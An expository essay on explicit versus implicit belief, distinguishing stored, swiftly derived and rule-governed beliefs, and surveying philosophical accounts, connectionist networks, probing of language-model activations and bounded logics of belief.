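# Explicit and implicit belief: how to tell what a system believes without storing it, and whether its rules count as beliefs

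## Explicit belief, implicit belief and the two kinds of implicit belief

A belief is the attitude of regarding a claim as true. Philosophers call the claim a proposition, which is what a sentence expresses, so "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. They call belief, hope, doubt and desire propositional attitudes. In ordinary English "I believe" often signals faith or uncertainty, but the philosophical term implies neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) points out that many beliefs in this sense are mundane, such as the belief that one has a head, and that a person can hold them without thinking about them.

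Philosophers usually call a belief explicit if it has its own representation somewhere in the believer, and implicit if it seems to have none. For example, most people regard it as true that Jakarta is bigger than a breadbox, though hardly anyone has ever had the thought (the example is from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). A calculator or a language model may likewise act on information that an engineer could not find written down anywhere inside it, so looking through its memory may not be enough to tell what it believes.

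### Beliefs as stored representations

Suppose Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, doesn't think about it for several days, then remembers it while watching a video about molluscs with a daughter and tells her. The natural explanation is that reading left a representation in Kai's memory, which later helped cause the remark. A representation is an internal state or symbol that stands for something and can be accurate or inaccurate. The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia, which also describes an imaginary robot that works the same way. The robot's memory contains a machine-language sentence meaning that water is H2O, and when someone asks which elements make up water, the robot retrieves that sentence and uses it to answer.

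A sentence in memory is a belief only if the system uses it as true, drawing conclusions from it and relying on it in making plans. A person can represent that it is raining without believing it, because they are imagining rain or supposing it for the sake of argument. Philosophers say, metaphorically, that a representation used as true is in the "belief box". An explicit belief is a belief whose content the system itself stores, or has active, as a representation that it uses as true.

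The words "stores" and "has active" correspond to the distinction between standing and occurrent belief. Harry thinks plaid ties are hideous, but the thought seldom crosses his mind. When it does, his belief is occurrent, and the rest of the time it is standing. (Many writers say "dispositional" instead of "standing", which can be confusing because some of them also use "dispositional" for beliefs with no representation at all.) On the stored-representation picture, an explicit belief is standing while its representation is in memory and becomes occurrent when something retrieves that representation. Harry's belief, like any explicit belief, therefore stays explicit when he isn't thinking about it.

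### Why storage is not enough

Anyone who knows that there are 8 planets also seems to believe that there are fewer than 9, fewer than 10, and so on for every larger number. If each of these beliefs needed its own representation, no finite memory could hold them all, and nobody has a reason to store even the first hundred. Almost any fact raises the same problem, because it has endless trivial consequences.

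One response is to deny that people believe these things until the question comes up. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science leans towards this view in discussing the proposition that Ronald McDonald was never president of the United States. It suggests that readers presumably did not currently believe this before meeting the example, though one may want to say that they believed it "tacitly", since they would have agreed at once. Whether we say they believed it matters little here, because the proposition doesn't help explain anything they do. It matters more when an unconsidered proposition does help explain someone's behaviour. For example, a teacher who wants one cardboard disc for each planet may pick up a packet of ten without ever considering whether there are fewer than ten planets, yet her choice makes sense only if she took it for granted that there are.

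Another proposal is that people store some information in a different format. Several philosophers have argued that some mental representations are more like maps than like sentences, which could explain how people believe many things without storing each one separately. A map of the solar system that shows eight planets also shows that there are fewer than 9, fewer than 10 and fewer than a thousand, without a separate entry for each. Maps are also easy to update. Moving a mountain north on a map changes its distance from every other feature, whereas updating a list of sentences would take a string of inferences. But a map cannot easily leave open how many lakes lie east of the mountain, as the sentence "there are some lakes east of the mountain" does, and it is unclear how one map could hold the inconsistent beliefs that real people have. Maps may explain some of what people believe without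 storing it separately, but a general account is still needed.

Most philosophers who favour stored representations have therefore accepted a second category, implicit belief, for beliefs whose content the system does not itself store. On the usual proposal, a person implicitly believes something if they could quickly derive it from what they believe explicitly. "Quickly" is a matter of degree, but a person who stores "there are 8 planets" clearly counts as believing that there are fewer than 100, because deriving this takes only a moment's arithmetic.

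### The conclusion and the rule

That proposal covers only some cases. A very small system might store two sentences, "the shop opens at nine" and "it is eight", and conclude from them "the shop is shut".

Before the system concludes that the shop is shut, nothing in its memory has that content, but the system is one easy step away from it. At this point the system has a derived belief, which is an implicit belief whose content it can reach quickly from its explicit beliefs. The explicit beliefs it starts from together form its explicit base. Drawing the conclusion and storing it is enough to make the belief that the shop is shut explicit, like the other two, and to add it to the base from which the system can derive more.

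To get from the two sentences to the conclusion, the system also had to move in accordance with a rule, roughly that a shop is shut at any time before it opens. The system never stored this rule and can't derive it from its explicit base, which mentions only one shop and one time. The rule is evident only in the transition, the step in which two representations cause a third. If the system believes the rule at all, the belief is of another kind, a governing belief, which is a supposed implicit belief that consists in a rule by which the system moves between representations.

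Philosophers disagree about whether any such rule is a belief. The rule resembles a belief in that it is general, shapes what the system concludes about every shop it meets, and can be mistaken. If a bar opens at nine in the evening and closes at two, the rule leads the system to conclude wrongly that the bar is shut at one in the morning. We would naturally say that a person who reasoned this way thinks places are always shut before their opening hour. Daniel Dennett made this way of talking famous with his example of a chess program, which a rival programmer described as thinking it should get its queen out early, although it represented nothing of the sort. On the other side, the system cannot use the rule as it uses "the shop opens at nine". It cannot recall the rule, combine it with something new, or drop it on learning about bars.

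A system can also carry unwritten information that does not quite fit either kind. In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) describes a program for finding faults in circuits that never checks the capacitors until it has verified the power supply. When the program reaches the instruction to check the capacitors, the system carries the information that the power supply is working by having reached that step, even if no symbol in its memory means that. His other example is a set of directions to his house that uses only lefts, rights and landmarks. The directions determine where he lives, but nobody could work out the location by reasoning from them. One has to follow them on the ground or on a detailed map, so part of the information is in the layout of the streets. Both cases are closer to the governing kind, because they depend on instructions that the system carries out, although their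 content is not a rule of inference. They are not derived beliefs, because the system has no stored premises from which the content would follow.

### Four accounts of what a belief is

Whether an unstored rule can be a belief depends partly on what beliefs are, and there are four main accounts.

Representationalists hold that to believe something is to have a representation of it that plays the right causal role in one's thinking. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, the best-known defender of this view, took the representations to be sentences in an inner language of thought. A representationalist starts from what the system stores and must then decide how much else counts as belief.

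Dispositionalists hold that believing something means being disposed to act, think and feel as if it were true, and that internal structure is incidental. If an alien became a tax lawyer and a football fan, and behaved in every way like its neighbours, it would be natural to say that it believed a field goal is worth three points, whatever was in its head. The belief that there are fewer than 12 planets presents no special difficulty for a dispositionalist, since a person can be ready to agree with it without storing a representation of it.

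Interpretationists also look to patterns of behaviour, and tie belief to how an observer can interpret them. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) described the intentional stance, a strategy in which an observer treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the full sense. The observer starts by assuming that the system believes everything its beliefs imply and then narrows that set, which is the reverse of the representationalist's procedure. Dennett accepted that people sometimes believe that a particular sentence is true, but thought these cases a poor guide to belief in general.

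Functionalists hold that a belief is any state with the right typical causes and effects. Perception and reasoning produce it, and it combines with desires to produce intentions and actions. Functionalism is compatible with the other accounts. Fodor was a functionalist who thought that representations play this causal role, and one can see dispositionalism as a form of functionalism that counts only the effects.

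These accounts disagree far more about the shop rule than about the planets. Nearly everyone can accept that someone who knows there are 8 planets believes there are fewer than 9, if only because this follows so easily from the stored belief. A rule that the system neither stores nor derives is harder for a representationalist. Denying that it is a belief may mean ignoring behaviour that looks just like believing. But if the representationalist counts all such behaviour as belief, the Stanford Encyclopedia warns, representationalism risks collapsing into one of its rivals. The choice of account also affects which systems can be believers. Older discussions generally counted thermostats and chess computers as believers only on a fairly strong dispositionalism, or in a derivative sense. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science suggests that large language models may have rich enough representations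 to qualify on a wider range of views.

### One vocabulary, several meanings

Psychologists use "implicit" differently. In memory research, it describes the effect of past exposure on performance without conscious recollection, as when a person who has forgotten a list of word pairs relearns it faster than a new one. In social psychology, implicit beliefs or attitudes are often racist or sexist ones that conflict with what a person openly endorses, and researchers look for them with indirect measures such as reaction times. In that research, "implicit" describes the test, not how the mind holds the attitude. Steiner's *Mental Explicitness* (2005) distinguishes a question about the attitude, whether a person can report or consciously access it, from a question about its content, whether the system represents that content explicitly. The visual system, for example, represents much that never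 reaches awareness. Implicit bias and implicit memory are therefore a separate subject, and some of what psychologists call implicit may well be explicit in the sense used here.

Philosophers are not much more consistent. "Derived belief" and "governing belief" are not established terms, and different writers use the established ones for different kinds of belief. Dennett's *Styles of Mental Representation* (1983) distinguishes explicit, implicit and tacit representation, and Spitzer's *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence* (2016) summarises the distinction with two examples. A system that explicitly represents that Eeyore is a donkey and that all donkeys have ears implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears. A pocket calculator represents arithmetic tacitly, because engineers built its circuits to produce the right sums without looking up a rule. Dennett's "tacit" therefore fits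 the governing kind, while the Open Encyclopedia uses the word for the derived kind in the Ronald McDonald case.

The computer scientist Hector Levesque used "explicit" and "implicit" in 1984 to address a defect in standard logics of belief, in which an agent believes every logical consequence of its beliefs. He gave the agent a fairly small set of explicit beliefs and an infinite set of implicit ones, which includes all those consequences. Levesque's and Dennett's senses of "implicit" are both broader than "derived belief", because neither requires that the agent could derive the consequence quickly, or at all. Someone who stores a set of axioms would implicitly believe, in Levesque's sense, theorems that no human will ever prove.

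Another usage defines explicit states by what a person can say. In *The fragmented mind*, Drayson calls a mental state explicit if the person can put its content into a sentence when suitably prompted, citing Martin Davies's 2015 encyclopedia article on explicit and implicit knowledge for the definition. The belief that there are fewer than 12 planets is then explicit, since anyone can say so when asked. A pianist's knowledge of how to play "Moon River" may be implicit, even if the brain stores a detailed representation of the movements. Davies uses "tacit knowledge" for rules that work inside a system in a particular way. Cummins defines "inexplicit information" broadly enough to include anything the system has not put into symbols, but his examples are all of information that depends on the instructions a system executes. He declines to call an executed rule a belief.

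| Author | Explicit | Derived kind | Governing kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett (1983) | explicit representation | implicit representation, with no limit on difficulty | tacit representation |
| Levesque (1984) | explicit belief | implicit belief, with no limit on difficulty | no term |
| Cummins (1986) | explicit information | no separate term | inexplicit information (rules the system executes) |
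| Davies (2015) | explicit knowledge, which the person can state | no separate term; explicit if the person can state it | tacit knowledge |

### The order of questions

Given a system and a proposition that it seems to believe, one can put four questions in turn.

1. Does the system store the proposition, or have it active, as a representation that it uses as true? If so, the belief is explicit.
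2. If not, can the system reach the proposition quickly from its explicit base? If so, the belief is derived.
3. If it cannot, does the proposition state a rule that is at work in the system's transitions? Conformity to a rule, which is behaving as the rule requires from whatever cause, does not settle this. A system that kept a long list of shops and times, each marked "open" or "shut", could give the same answers as one that moves by the general rule.
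4. If a rule is at work, is it something the system believes, or only part of how the system operates?

A dispositionalist may object to the order, since on that account a proposition can count as a belief before anyone has looked inside the system. The order is still useful because the first three questions are about what the system contains and how its states cause one another. People who disagree about the nature of belief can often agree on those answers, which leaves only the fourth question in dispute.

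## Finding out what a system stores explicitly

A system reaches its derived beliefs from its explicit base, and its governing beliefs, if it has any, lie outside that base. To find either kind, we have to know what the base contains. This is easy for an imaginary robot with sentences in its memory, but harder for a brain, a map or a neural network, because philosophers disagree about what it means to store something explicitly.

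According to the philosopher Gilbert Harman, an explicit belief is a real state of the believer that can help cause other beliefs or actions, whereas a merely implicit belief, such as the belief that 104 + 3 = 107, is not. An investigator who accepts this distinction still needs a way to recognise explicit beliefs.

### Separate symbols or ease of use

On the classical view, a system represents something explicitly if it contains a separate symbol for it. In his 1983 paper, Dennett required a physical token (one occurrence of a symbol, like a single printed word) that belongs to a language-like system of symbols and sits where it can affect what the system does, along with some mechanism for reading it. Martin Davies likewise thinks of explicit representations as language-like tokens that a system must access before it can use them. Steiner explains that Fodor added that a token carries its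 content through its syntax, the way its parts fit together. "Ann loves Bob" and "Bob loves Ann" have the same words but mean different things because their syntax differs.

In 1990 the cognitive scientist David Kirsh argued that this picture relies too much on printed words. A printed word has a definite location and meaning, keeps that meaning when someone moves it, and is immediately available to a reader. Information in a brain may have no definite location. Kirsh considered availability the important property, so he counted information as explicit to the extent that a process can quickly get at it and use it. He made "quickly" precise using constant time, a computing term meaning that the number of steps does not grow with the size of the input.

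Suppose a program stores the number 3,003 as a list of its prime factors, 3, 7, 11 and 13. The program can find out whether the number is divisible by 7 just by looking for a 7 in the list, but it has to multiply the factors to find out whether the number is greater than 3,000. If it stores the numeral "3003" instead, it can compare the number with 3,000 digit by digit, but has to do a division to test whether it is divisible by 7.

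On the classical view, neither version explicitly represents that the number is greater than 3,000, because neither contains a token that means this. On Kirsh's view, the numeral makes the number's size close to explicit and the list does not. The answer also depends on the program that reads them. A program with a table of the products of all short lists of primes could look up the size in one step, so the same list would represent the size more explicitly for that program.

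Kirsh's proposal fits behaviour well, since it predicts which questions the program will answer quickly. But it counts too many beliefs as explicit. Someone who stores "there are 8 planets" can reach "there are fewer than 9" almost at once, so the second belief would be nearly as explicit as the first, and stored and derived beliefs would differ only in degree. Steiner raises two further objections to the views that grew out of Kirsh's. The first concerns views such as Andy Clark's, which requires explicit information to be usable in many ways as well as easily. This excludes information that only one specialised part of the brain can use, even if that part plainly contains a representation of it. The second is that these views do not clearly distinguish information that a system could access from information that it is accessing now.

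The classical view has the opposite fault. Neuroscientists have found no sign that each thought has its own neurons, and the same neurons seem to help represent many things. Steiner's compromise is that a system explicitly represents something at a given time if it then contains a distinct structure whose function is to carry that content. The structure may share some parts with others, as long as it does not coincide completely with another. *Explicitness with psychological ground* also defends a middle position, which keeps a structural requirement but allows explicitness to come in degrees.

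When sorting beliefs, it is best to treat structure and ease of use as separate questions. A belief is explicit if and only if some structure carries its content, and a derived belief is further away the more computation it takes to reach it from that content. The program with the list explicitly represents the factors of 3,003. It can derive that the number is divisible by 7 in one short step, and that it is greater than 3,000 with a few multiplications.

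### The program and the running system

An investigator can also look for these structures in the wrong place. Cummins warned against reading a system's representations off the text of its program, because what matters is what the system represents while it is running. He illustrated this with a variation on Dennett's chess program. Suppose the code never mentions early queen moves and contains only an instruction to adopt the goal of deploying the highest-rated piece whenever a certain situation arises. If that situation usually arises early in the game, when the queen is the highest-rated piece, the running program will regularly construct the goal "deploy the queen". A search of the code would miss it. (Dennett had in mind a program that never constructs this goal, which is a harder case.)

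An observer can also find a sentence in a system's code and wrongly credit the system with it. A chess program's code may be stored on the same computer, but a separate piece of software, the interpreter, reads it and carries out its instructions. The chess program itself cannot consult those instructions, but it does have access to the record of the board that it creates when it follows an instruction to update the current position. For Cummins, a representation like this counts as a belief only if the system can also use it as a premise in reasoning and assess it against evidence.

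### Maps

The stored items discussed so far have resembled sentences, each with one content. Some philosophers compare beliefs to maps instead, including David Lewis in *Reduction of Mind* (1994) and David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson in *Philosophy of Mind and Cognition* (1996). Elisabeth Camp argued in *Thinking with Maps* (2007) that a creature could reason systematically with maps.

A map of 100 towns fixes 4,950 distances between pairs of towns, although the mapmaker drew none of them. Adding one more town fixes another 100. It seems arbitrary to say that the map stores some of these distances and that the rest follow from them. If beliefs are like this, there may be no line between explicit and derived belief, and Lewis concluded that "beliefs" would be a bogus plural. A person would have one large system of belief, which others could describe in any number of sentences.

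A representationalist can reply that maps have parts too. The mapmaker drew a mark for each town, and moving one mark doesn't change the distances among the other towns. The map stores these marks in their positions, and a user has to read off everything else. The user can see at a glance that one town is north of another, but may need a computer to find the shortest route through thirty towns, even though the map determines the answer. So what a map stores still differs from what its user must work out, though some cases are unclear. Those cases matter little, because a fact that the user can see at a glance counts as something they believe whether or not the map stores it.

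Using a map still requires governing beliefs. For example, a reader who takes the top of the map to be north relies on that belief in every judgement about direction, whether or not it is written on the map.

### Networks without separate beliefs

*Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), by William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon, describes a small neural network that seemed to lack the separate marks a map has. A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight, and training adjusts the weights until the network gives the right outputs. Their network had 16 input units, 1 output unit and 4 hidden units between them. They trained it to classify 16 propositions, such as that dogs have fur, as true or false. It learned to do so, but they could not point to a weight or group of weights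 that stored only "dogs have fur", because the same weights helped produce all the answers.

They then trained a second network of the same size on 17 propositions, the original 16 and one more. It learned these too, but its weights were different throughout, and comparing the two networks revealed no shared part that could be the belief that dogs have fur. Steiner calls this superpositional storage, where the same parts of a system store many contents at once. On his account it isn't explicit representation, although contents stored this way can still affect what a network does.

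We ordinarily assume that one of a person's beliefs can cause an action while another plays no part in it. A man may believe both that the corner shop sells milk and that his friend works there, yet go only for the milk. Ramsey, Stich and Garon concluded that if human memory works like these networks, the man's brain may contain nothing that corresponds to this difference, and there would be no beliefs of the kind that everyday explanations assume.

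The argument is strongest for standing beliefs, because processing "dogs have fur" produces a particular pattern of activity in the network's hidden units, and that is a separate event even if the stored weights have no separate parts. It is also unclear how far the result extends to bigger networks, since this one has only four hidden units and the propositions have to share them. Researchers have since changed individual facts in large language models by editing a middle layer, which suggests that storage in those models is at least partly separable.

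### Reading a language model's activations

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) also distinguishes a network's lasting weights from its passing activity. He locates its standing attitudes in the weights and its occurrent attitudes in the activations, the values its units take on while processing a particular input. A language model would then believe that Paris is the capital of France even when nobody is running it, much as a sleeping person does.

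Chalmers wants researchers to explain AI systems in terms of their attitudes to whole propositions, which he calls propositional interpretability. Researchers need to know more than which concepts are active, since a system with the concepts of killing and humans active could be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". They also need to identify the attitude, since the system might believe the proposition, suppose it or aim at it. His long-term goal is "thought logging", a running record of all of a system's attitudes. A complete record may be impossible, because any belief has endless trivial consequences, so he suggests recording only the active attitudes or the most significant ones.

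Researchers usually look for these attitudes with a probe, a small separate model trained to read a piece of information from a network's activations. In one experiment that Chalmers discusses, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello, then trained probes to tell from its activations which pieces were on which squares. The probes worked, but this showed only that the activations correlated with the state of the board, which could be true even if the network did not use that information. Researchers can test whether a network uses the information by changing the activations. When Li and colleagues changed the activations for a black piece on a square to those for a white piece, the network chose moves that better suited the altered board.

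Othello is a convenient case because training a probe requires examples with known answers, and researchers know where the pieces are. An ordinary probe can detect only a proposition that someone thought of in advance. Feng and colleagues partly avoided this limit by training one probe to find names, another to find countries and a third to find which name goes with which country. Together these can recover a proposition such as "Greg lives in Italy". Another method, the sparse autoencoder, describes a model's activations as a small number of active features drawn from a very large set. It does not require a list of propositions in advance, but researchers have mostly found single concepts with it, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

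### Four requirements for a belief

Many researchers search for beliefs in language models by looking for an internal representation of truth, meaning a difference in activations between sentences the model treats as true and sentences it treats as false. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, proposed four requirements for such a representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree.

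Accuracy means that the readings should mostly be correct when we expect the model to know the answer. One reason to credit a model with beliefs is that true beliefs would explain its success. But researchers can only check accuracy on settled questions, where truth correlates with other properties, such as being easy to verify online, and a probe may detect one of those instead. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that Azaria and Mitchell had developed using sentences without negations, such as "Penguins can fly". When they added negated sentences, accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

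*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) raises a similar worry, that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement sounds. It also gives some reason to think they detect more than popular opinion. A probe for statements that people believed in a past era found a direction in the activations almost at right angles to the one for truth, so the two signals were nearly unrelated.

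Coherence means that the readings should fit together logically and extend to combinations of sentences. If a model strongly believes that Paris is in France, it should strongly disbelieve that Paris is not in France, and rewording a sentence should make no difference. Researchers can test coherence without knowing which sentences are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer's probabilities for "even" and "odd" must add up to one. Coherence alone is a weak test, because readings that tracked what most Westerners believe may be roughly coherent too.

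Uniformity means the same way of reading the mark should work for every subject, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Without it, researchers could not use a probe to find out what a model believes about questions they cannot answer themselves. The evidence so far is mildly discouraging. Marks and Tegmark found cases where the direction for truth differed even between plain and negated statements about cities.

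Use means that the model should rely on the mark as one relies on a belief when working out what to output. Suppose researchers push a model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model then recommends taking a newspaper out in the rain, that is evidence of use. This is hard to test in general because a belief's effect depends on what else is going on in the system. For example, true beliefs are useful both for informing people and for deceiving them.

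Of the four requirements, use comes closest to the idea of an explicit belief, since a stored sentence is a belief only if the system treats it as true. Accuracy is more of a starting point for research, because false beliefs are still beliefs, and Herrmann and Levinstein expect to look for those once they have a reliable way of finding true ones. They also accept that a model without a uniform mark might have beliefs in some sense, though it would have no single representation of truth.

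### Whether decoded beliefs drive choices

Several groups in 2026 directly tested whether models use the information they store. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) studied Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. In one experiment, they falsely told a model that the artist George Auriol worked in London, then asked where he worked. As the model reasoned, they copied its internal states into a separate run of the same model, which turned them into text. They counted how often the text mentioned Paris, the true answer, and how often it mentioned London. They then subtracted London's rate from Paris's, so a positive score means the true answer dominates.

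Gemma's median score on such factual questions was 0.45 when the prompt contained no false claim, 0.34 when it only mentioned the false answer in an unrelated sentence, and −0.35 when it asserted the false answer. The measure therefore depends mainly on what the prompt asserts, and much less on whether the false answer appears in it.

The researchers then took internal states that encoded the answer a model had not chosen and added them at intervals as it reasoned. This shifted the gap between the model's scores for the two answers as intended in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, depending on the model and task, against 50% by chance. These figures count shifts whether or not the final answer changed. So these representations influence choices. But the method decodes words like "Paris" instead of whole propositions, and strengthening "Paris" might favour that answer without changing what the model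 takes to be true about Auriol.

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) is about models that update probabilities as evidence comes in. Divergence in the choices decoded by probes predicted divergence in the models' actual choices. On noisy data, however, the decoded beliefs were too confident, possibly because the researchers had trained the probes on noiseless data. When they made one model's decoded beliefs less extreme, its measured divergence fell from 0.52 to 0.083 with low noise and from 0.58 to 0.059 with high noise. An apparent fault in a model's beliefs may therefore come from the probe.

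A model may also have several internal signals that look like confidence. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes work by Miao and Ungar, who found that the signal that best predicts whether an answer is correct is nearly unrelated to the one behind the model's stated confidence. Kumaran found that stated confidence better predicted whether a model would go on to give or withhold its answer than whether the answer was right. Changing the signal behind stated confidence in Gemma models also changed how often they withheld answers. If these findings hold, the representation that best meets the accuracy requirement may not be the one that best meets the use requirement. But *Not One Belief* reports a different pattern in Qwen2.5-7B, where a probe's reading moved with the answer the model kept over a conversation.

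Other researchers infer beliefs from outputs alone, as a dispositionalist might. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) estimated a single hidden number from a model's outputs and treated it as the model's degree of belief. For highly capable models, this number helped predict responses to new prompts. Asking a model directly is less reliable. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), simple models of behaviour predicted language models' choices well, but the factor a language model named as most important only partly matched the factors that seemed to drive its choices.

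*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes a test for whether the probability a model states could be the belief it acts on. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance of rain on many days, but advises taking an umbrella mainly on the days when it later rains. Its advice must then draw on information that the stated probability leaves out, so 60% cannot be all it believed about the rain. Passing the test would not show that the belief was explicit, because a model could act consistently on a proposition it stores, one it derives each time, or a rule.

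Even a good probe may detect a belief that the model formed only when asked. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) discusses an experiment in which a language model played a guessing game about a secret concept. When researchers probed for the secret later in the game, the reading drifted, and they took this to mean that the model's belief about the secret was changing. But the model may never have settled on a secret, in which case the probe showed only which concept it favoured at that moment. The same doubt applies to ordinary facts. If a probe detects "there are fewer than 100 planets" just after someone asks about it, the belief is explicit at that moment, but the model may have only just worked it out. Whether the model stored the belief beforehand depends on its weights, and these probes read only activations.

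## Testing whether a belief is derived

If a search finds no stored copy of a proposition in a system, the system may still be able to infer it quickly. In 1978 Dennett described a mind with a store of sentences and an "extrapolator-deducer", a mechanism that infers further conclusions from them when needed. Kaye (1990), in *Three Studies in Naturalized Philosophical Psychology*, notes that Dennett eventually rejected this picture. Hartry Field, also in 1978, defended a similar view, on which people believe what they store and what they are disposed to infer from it.

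### Swift derivability

This work led to a test called swift derivability. A system has a derived belief that p if it does not store p but would reach p from its explicit base, using the inferential resources it already has, within some limit on time or steps, and without new evidence. Those resources include the rules it can apply, the concepts it has and the amount it can keep in mind at once. The test excludes new evidence because many facts are quick to find out. A person sitting by a window could learn in a second whether it is raining, but may have no belief about it until they look.

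An adult who knows the one-digit sums by heart may never have considered whether 68 + 57 = 125. To check, they add 8 and 7 to get 15, keep the 5 and carry the 1, then add 6, 5 and 1 to get 12. These three additions take perhaps three seconds. If the limit for deriving a belief is five seconds, they already believed that 68 + 57 = 125 before they checked.

Kaye gives 78 × 67 = 5,226 as an example of something he does not believe until he calculates it. The same adult has to find four products (56, 49, 48 and 42), combine them into 546 and 4,680, and add those two numbers. This takes about a dozen steps, with several results to remember along the way, and few people could do it in five seconds.

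Both equations follow with equal certainty from what the person stores. They differ only in the effort needed to derive them, which varies from person to person. Someone practised at mental arithmetic who stores the same tables might do the multiplication in two seconds, and would then count as believing the answer. The five-second limit is also arbitrary, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a limit of this kind gives implicit belief no sharp boundary. An investigator should therefore report the distance as well as the verdict, so that someone who prefers a different limit can redo the classification.

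### Why quick steps do not add up

A system doesn't always believe what is one quick step from something it already believes. Suppose a woman has memorised a list of 1,000 small numbers but has never added them up, and that she can add a number to a running total in one second. She believes the sum of the first two numbers, because she can work it out in one second. If belief always extended one more quick step, she would also believe the sum of the first three, then of the first four, and so on up to the total of the whole list, even though working out that total would take her 999 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes.

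Whether a belief is derived depends on how long it takes to reach from the explicit base, not from the previous conclusion. Suppose the limit is five seconds and a person takes one second per addition. She believes the sum of the first six numbers, which takes five additions, but not the sum of the first seven. If she actually adds up the first six and remembers the result, that sum joins her explicit base, and she then has a derived belief about the sum of the first eleven. Thinking can therefore give a person new derived beliefs without new evidence.

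Two conclusions can also be within the limit separately but not together. If the limit is exactly five seconds and each conclusion takes four to reach, she has a derived belief in each, but not in the claim that both are true, which takes at least eight. None of this is due to vagueness, since it happens even when the limit is exact. A vague limit only makes it unclear at which step derived belief ends.

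### Logical omniscience

The best-known logic of belief, which Jaakko Hintikka published in 1962, has no such limit. It represents an agent's beliefs by a set of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. The agent believes p if p is true in every world in the set. If the agent believes p and p entails q, then q is also true in every world in the set, so the agent believes q. The agent also believes every logical truth, since logical truths hold in all possible worlds. Logicians call this logical omniscience.

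Levesque (1984), in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, confined logical omniscience to implicit belief. He modelled explicit belief with "situations" instead of possible worlds. In a situation, a sentence can be true, false, both or neither. Doyle (1989), in *Constructive Belief and Rational Representation*, takes Levesque's explicit beliefs to be those the agent assents to without prolonged thought. On that reading, 68 + 57 = 125 is an explicit belief even though the agent derives it.

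Assuming that an agent is logically omniscient is harmless when describing what follows from its beliefs, but it is a poor guide to what the agent knows. Kurt Konolige's *Belief and Incompleteness* imagines two advanced computer programs about to play chess. The first asks whether the second knows the rules, and it does. The first concludes that the second must then know whether White can force a win from the opening position. The second agrees after reflection, and they decide that there is no reason to play.

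The rules of chess settle whether White can force a win, because the game is finite. But there are far too many lines of play for either program, or any computer Konolige could foresee, to find the answer by search. Both programs went wrong by assuming that an agent knows all the consequences of its beliefs. The second program could have discovered its mistake by trying to produce the answer, as swift derivability requires.

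Konolige's own theory, which he developed in *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics*, gives each agent a base of sentences and a set of deduction rules. Doyle calls the sentences in the base manifest beliefs and the conclusions constructive beliefs. If M is the set of manifest beliefs and R the set of rules, the constructive beliefs are

C = {p : M ⊢ᴿ p},

which means all the sentences that the rules in R can derive from M. The rules must never lead from truth to falsehood, but there are usually too few of them to derive everything that follows logically.

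This avoids omniscience, but a short list of rules is not the same as a limit on effort, because the formula does not count how often the agent applies them. The woman with the memorised list needs only one rule for adding a number to a running total, and C would then contain the total of all 1,000. To capture swift derivability, the formula needs a bound:

Cₙ = {p : M ⊢ᴿ p in at most n steps}.

If the limit is n = 5 steps and each step is one addition, the sum of the first six numbers counts as a derived belief, but the sum of the first seven doesn't because it takes six additions.

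A system's rules need not be logically valid either. Doyle points out that common sense relies on defaults, such as assuming that a bird can fly unless something more specific overrides this. A person who learns that their neighbour keeps a bird may conclude at once that it can fly, although this doesn't follow. Doyle also proposes that an agent's constructive beliefs are the conclusions it would be most useful for the agent to draw, as judged by its own preferences and expectations. One can accept the point about defaults without accepting that theory. Whether a belief is derived depends on the inferences the system actually makes, including bad ones like the shop rule that failed for bars.

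One of the logics in Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern's *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* adds the requirement that an agent must be aware of a concept before it can have beliefs about it. Someone who has never heard of prime numbers has no derived belief that 7 is prime, even if they know their multiplication tables.

More recent logics start from the explicit base. Lorini (2018), in *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases*, treats an agent's explicit beliefs as exactly the sentences in its base. Its implicit beliefs are whatever follows from the base together with what all the agents take for granted (the common ground). Suppose Ann and Bob each store "it is Monday", and it is common ground that if it is Monday, the museum is shut. Both then implicitly believe that the museum is shut, although neither stores it. If Ann also stores that Bob believes it is Monday, she implicitly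 believes that Bob implicitly believes the museum is shut.

*Decision Procedures for Epistemic Logic Exploiting Belief Bases*, by Lorini and Romero, gives algorithms for reasoning in epistemic logics that use belief bases. These logics show where an agent's implicit beliefs come from, but they count every consequence of its explicit beliefs as an implicit belief, so an investigator who wants derived beliefs has to add a limit on which consequences count.

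### Believing and being ready to believe

Some philosophers doubt that any limit would pick out beliefs. Robert Audi argued in 1994 that a dispositional (or standing) belief differs from a disposition to believe, which is only a readiness to form a belief. In a passage that Kaye quotes, Audi considered the proposition that the sun is more than 100.542 miles away. He had never perceived or inferred this before it occurred to him, so he doubted that he had already formed the belief.

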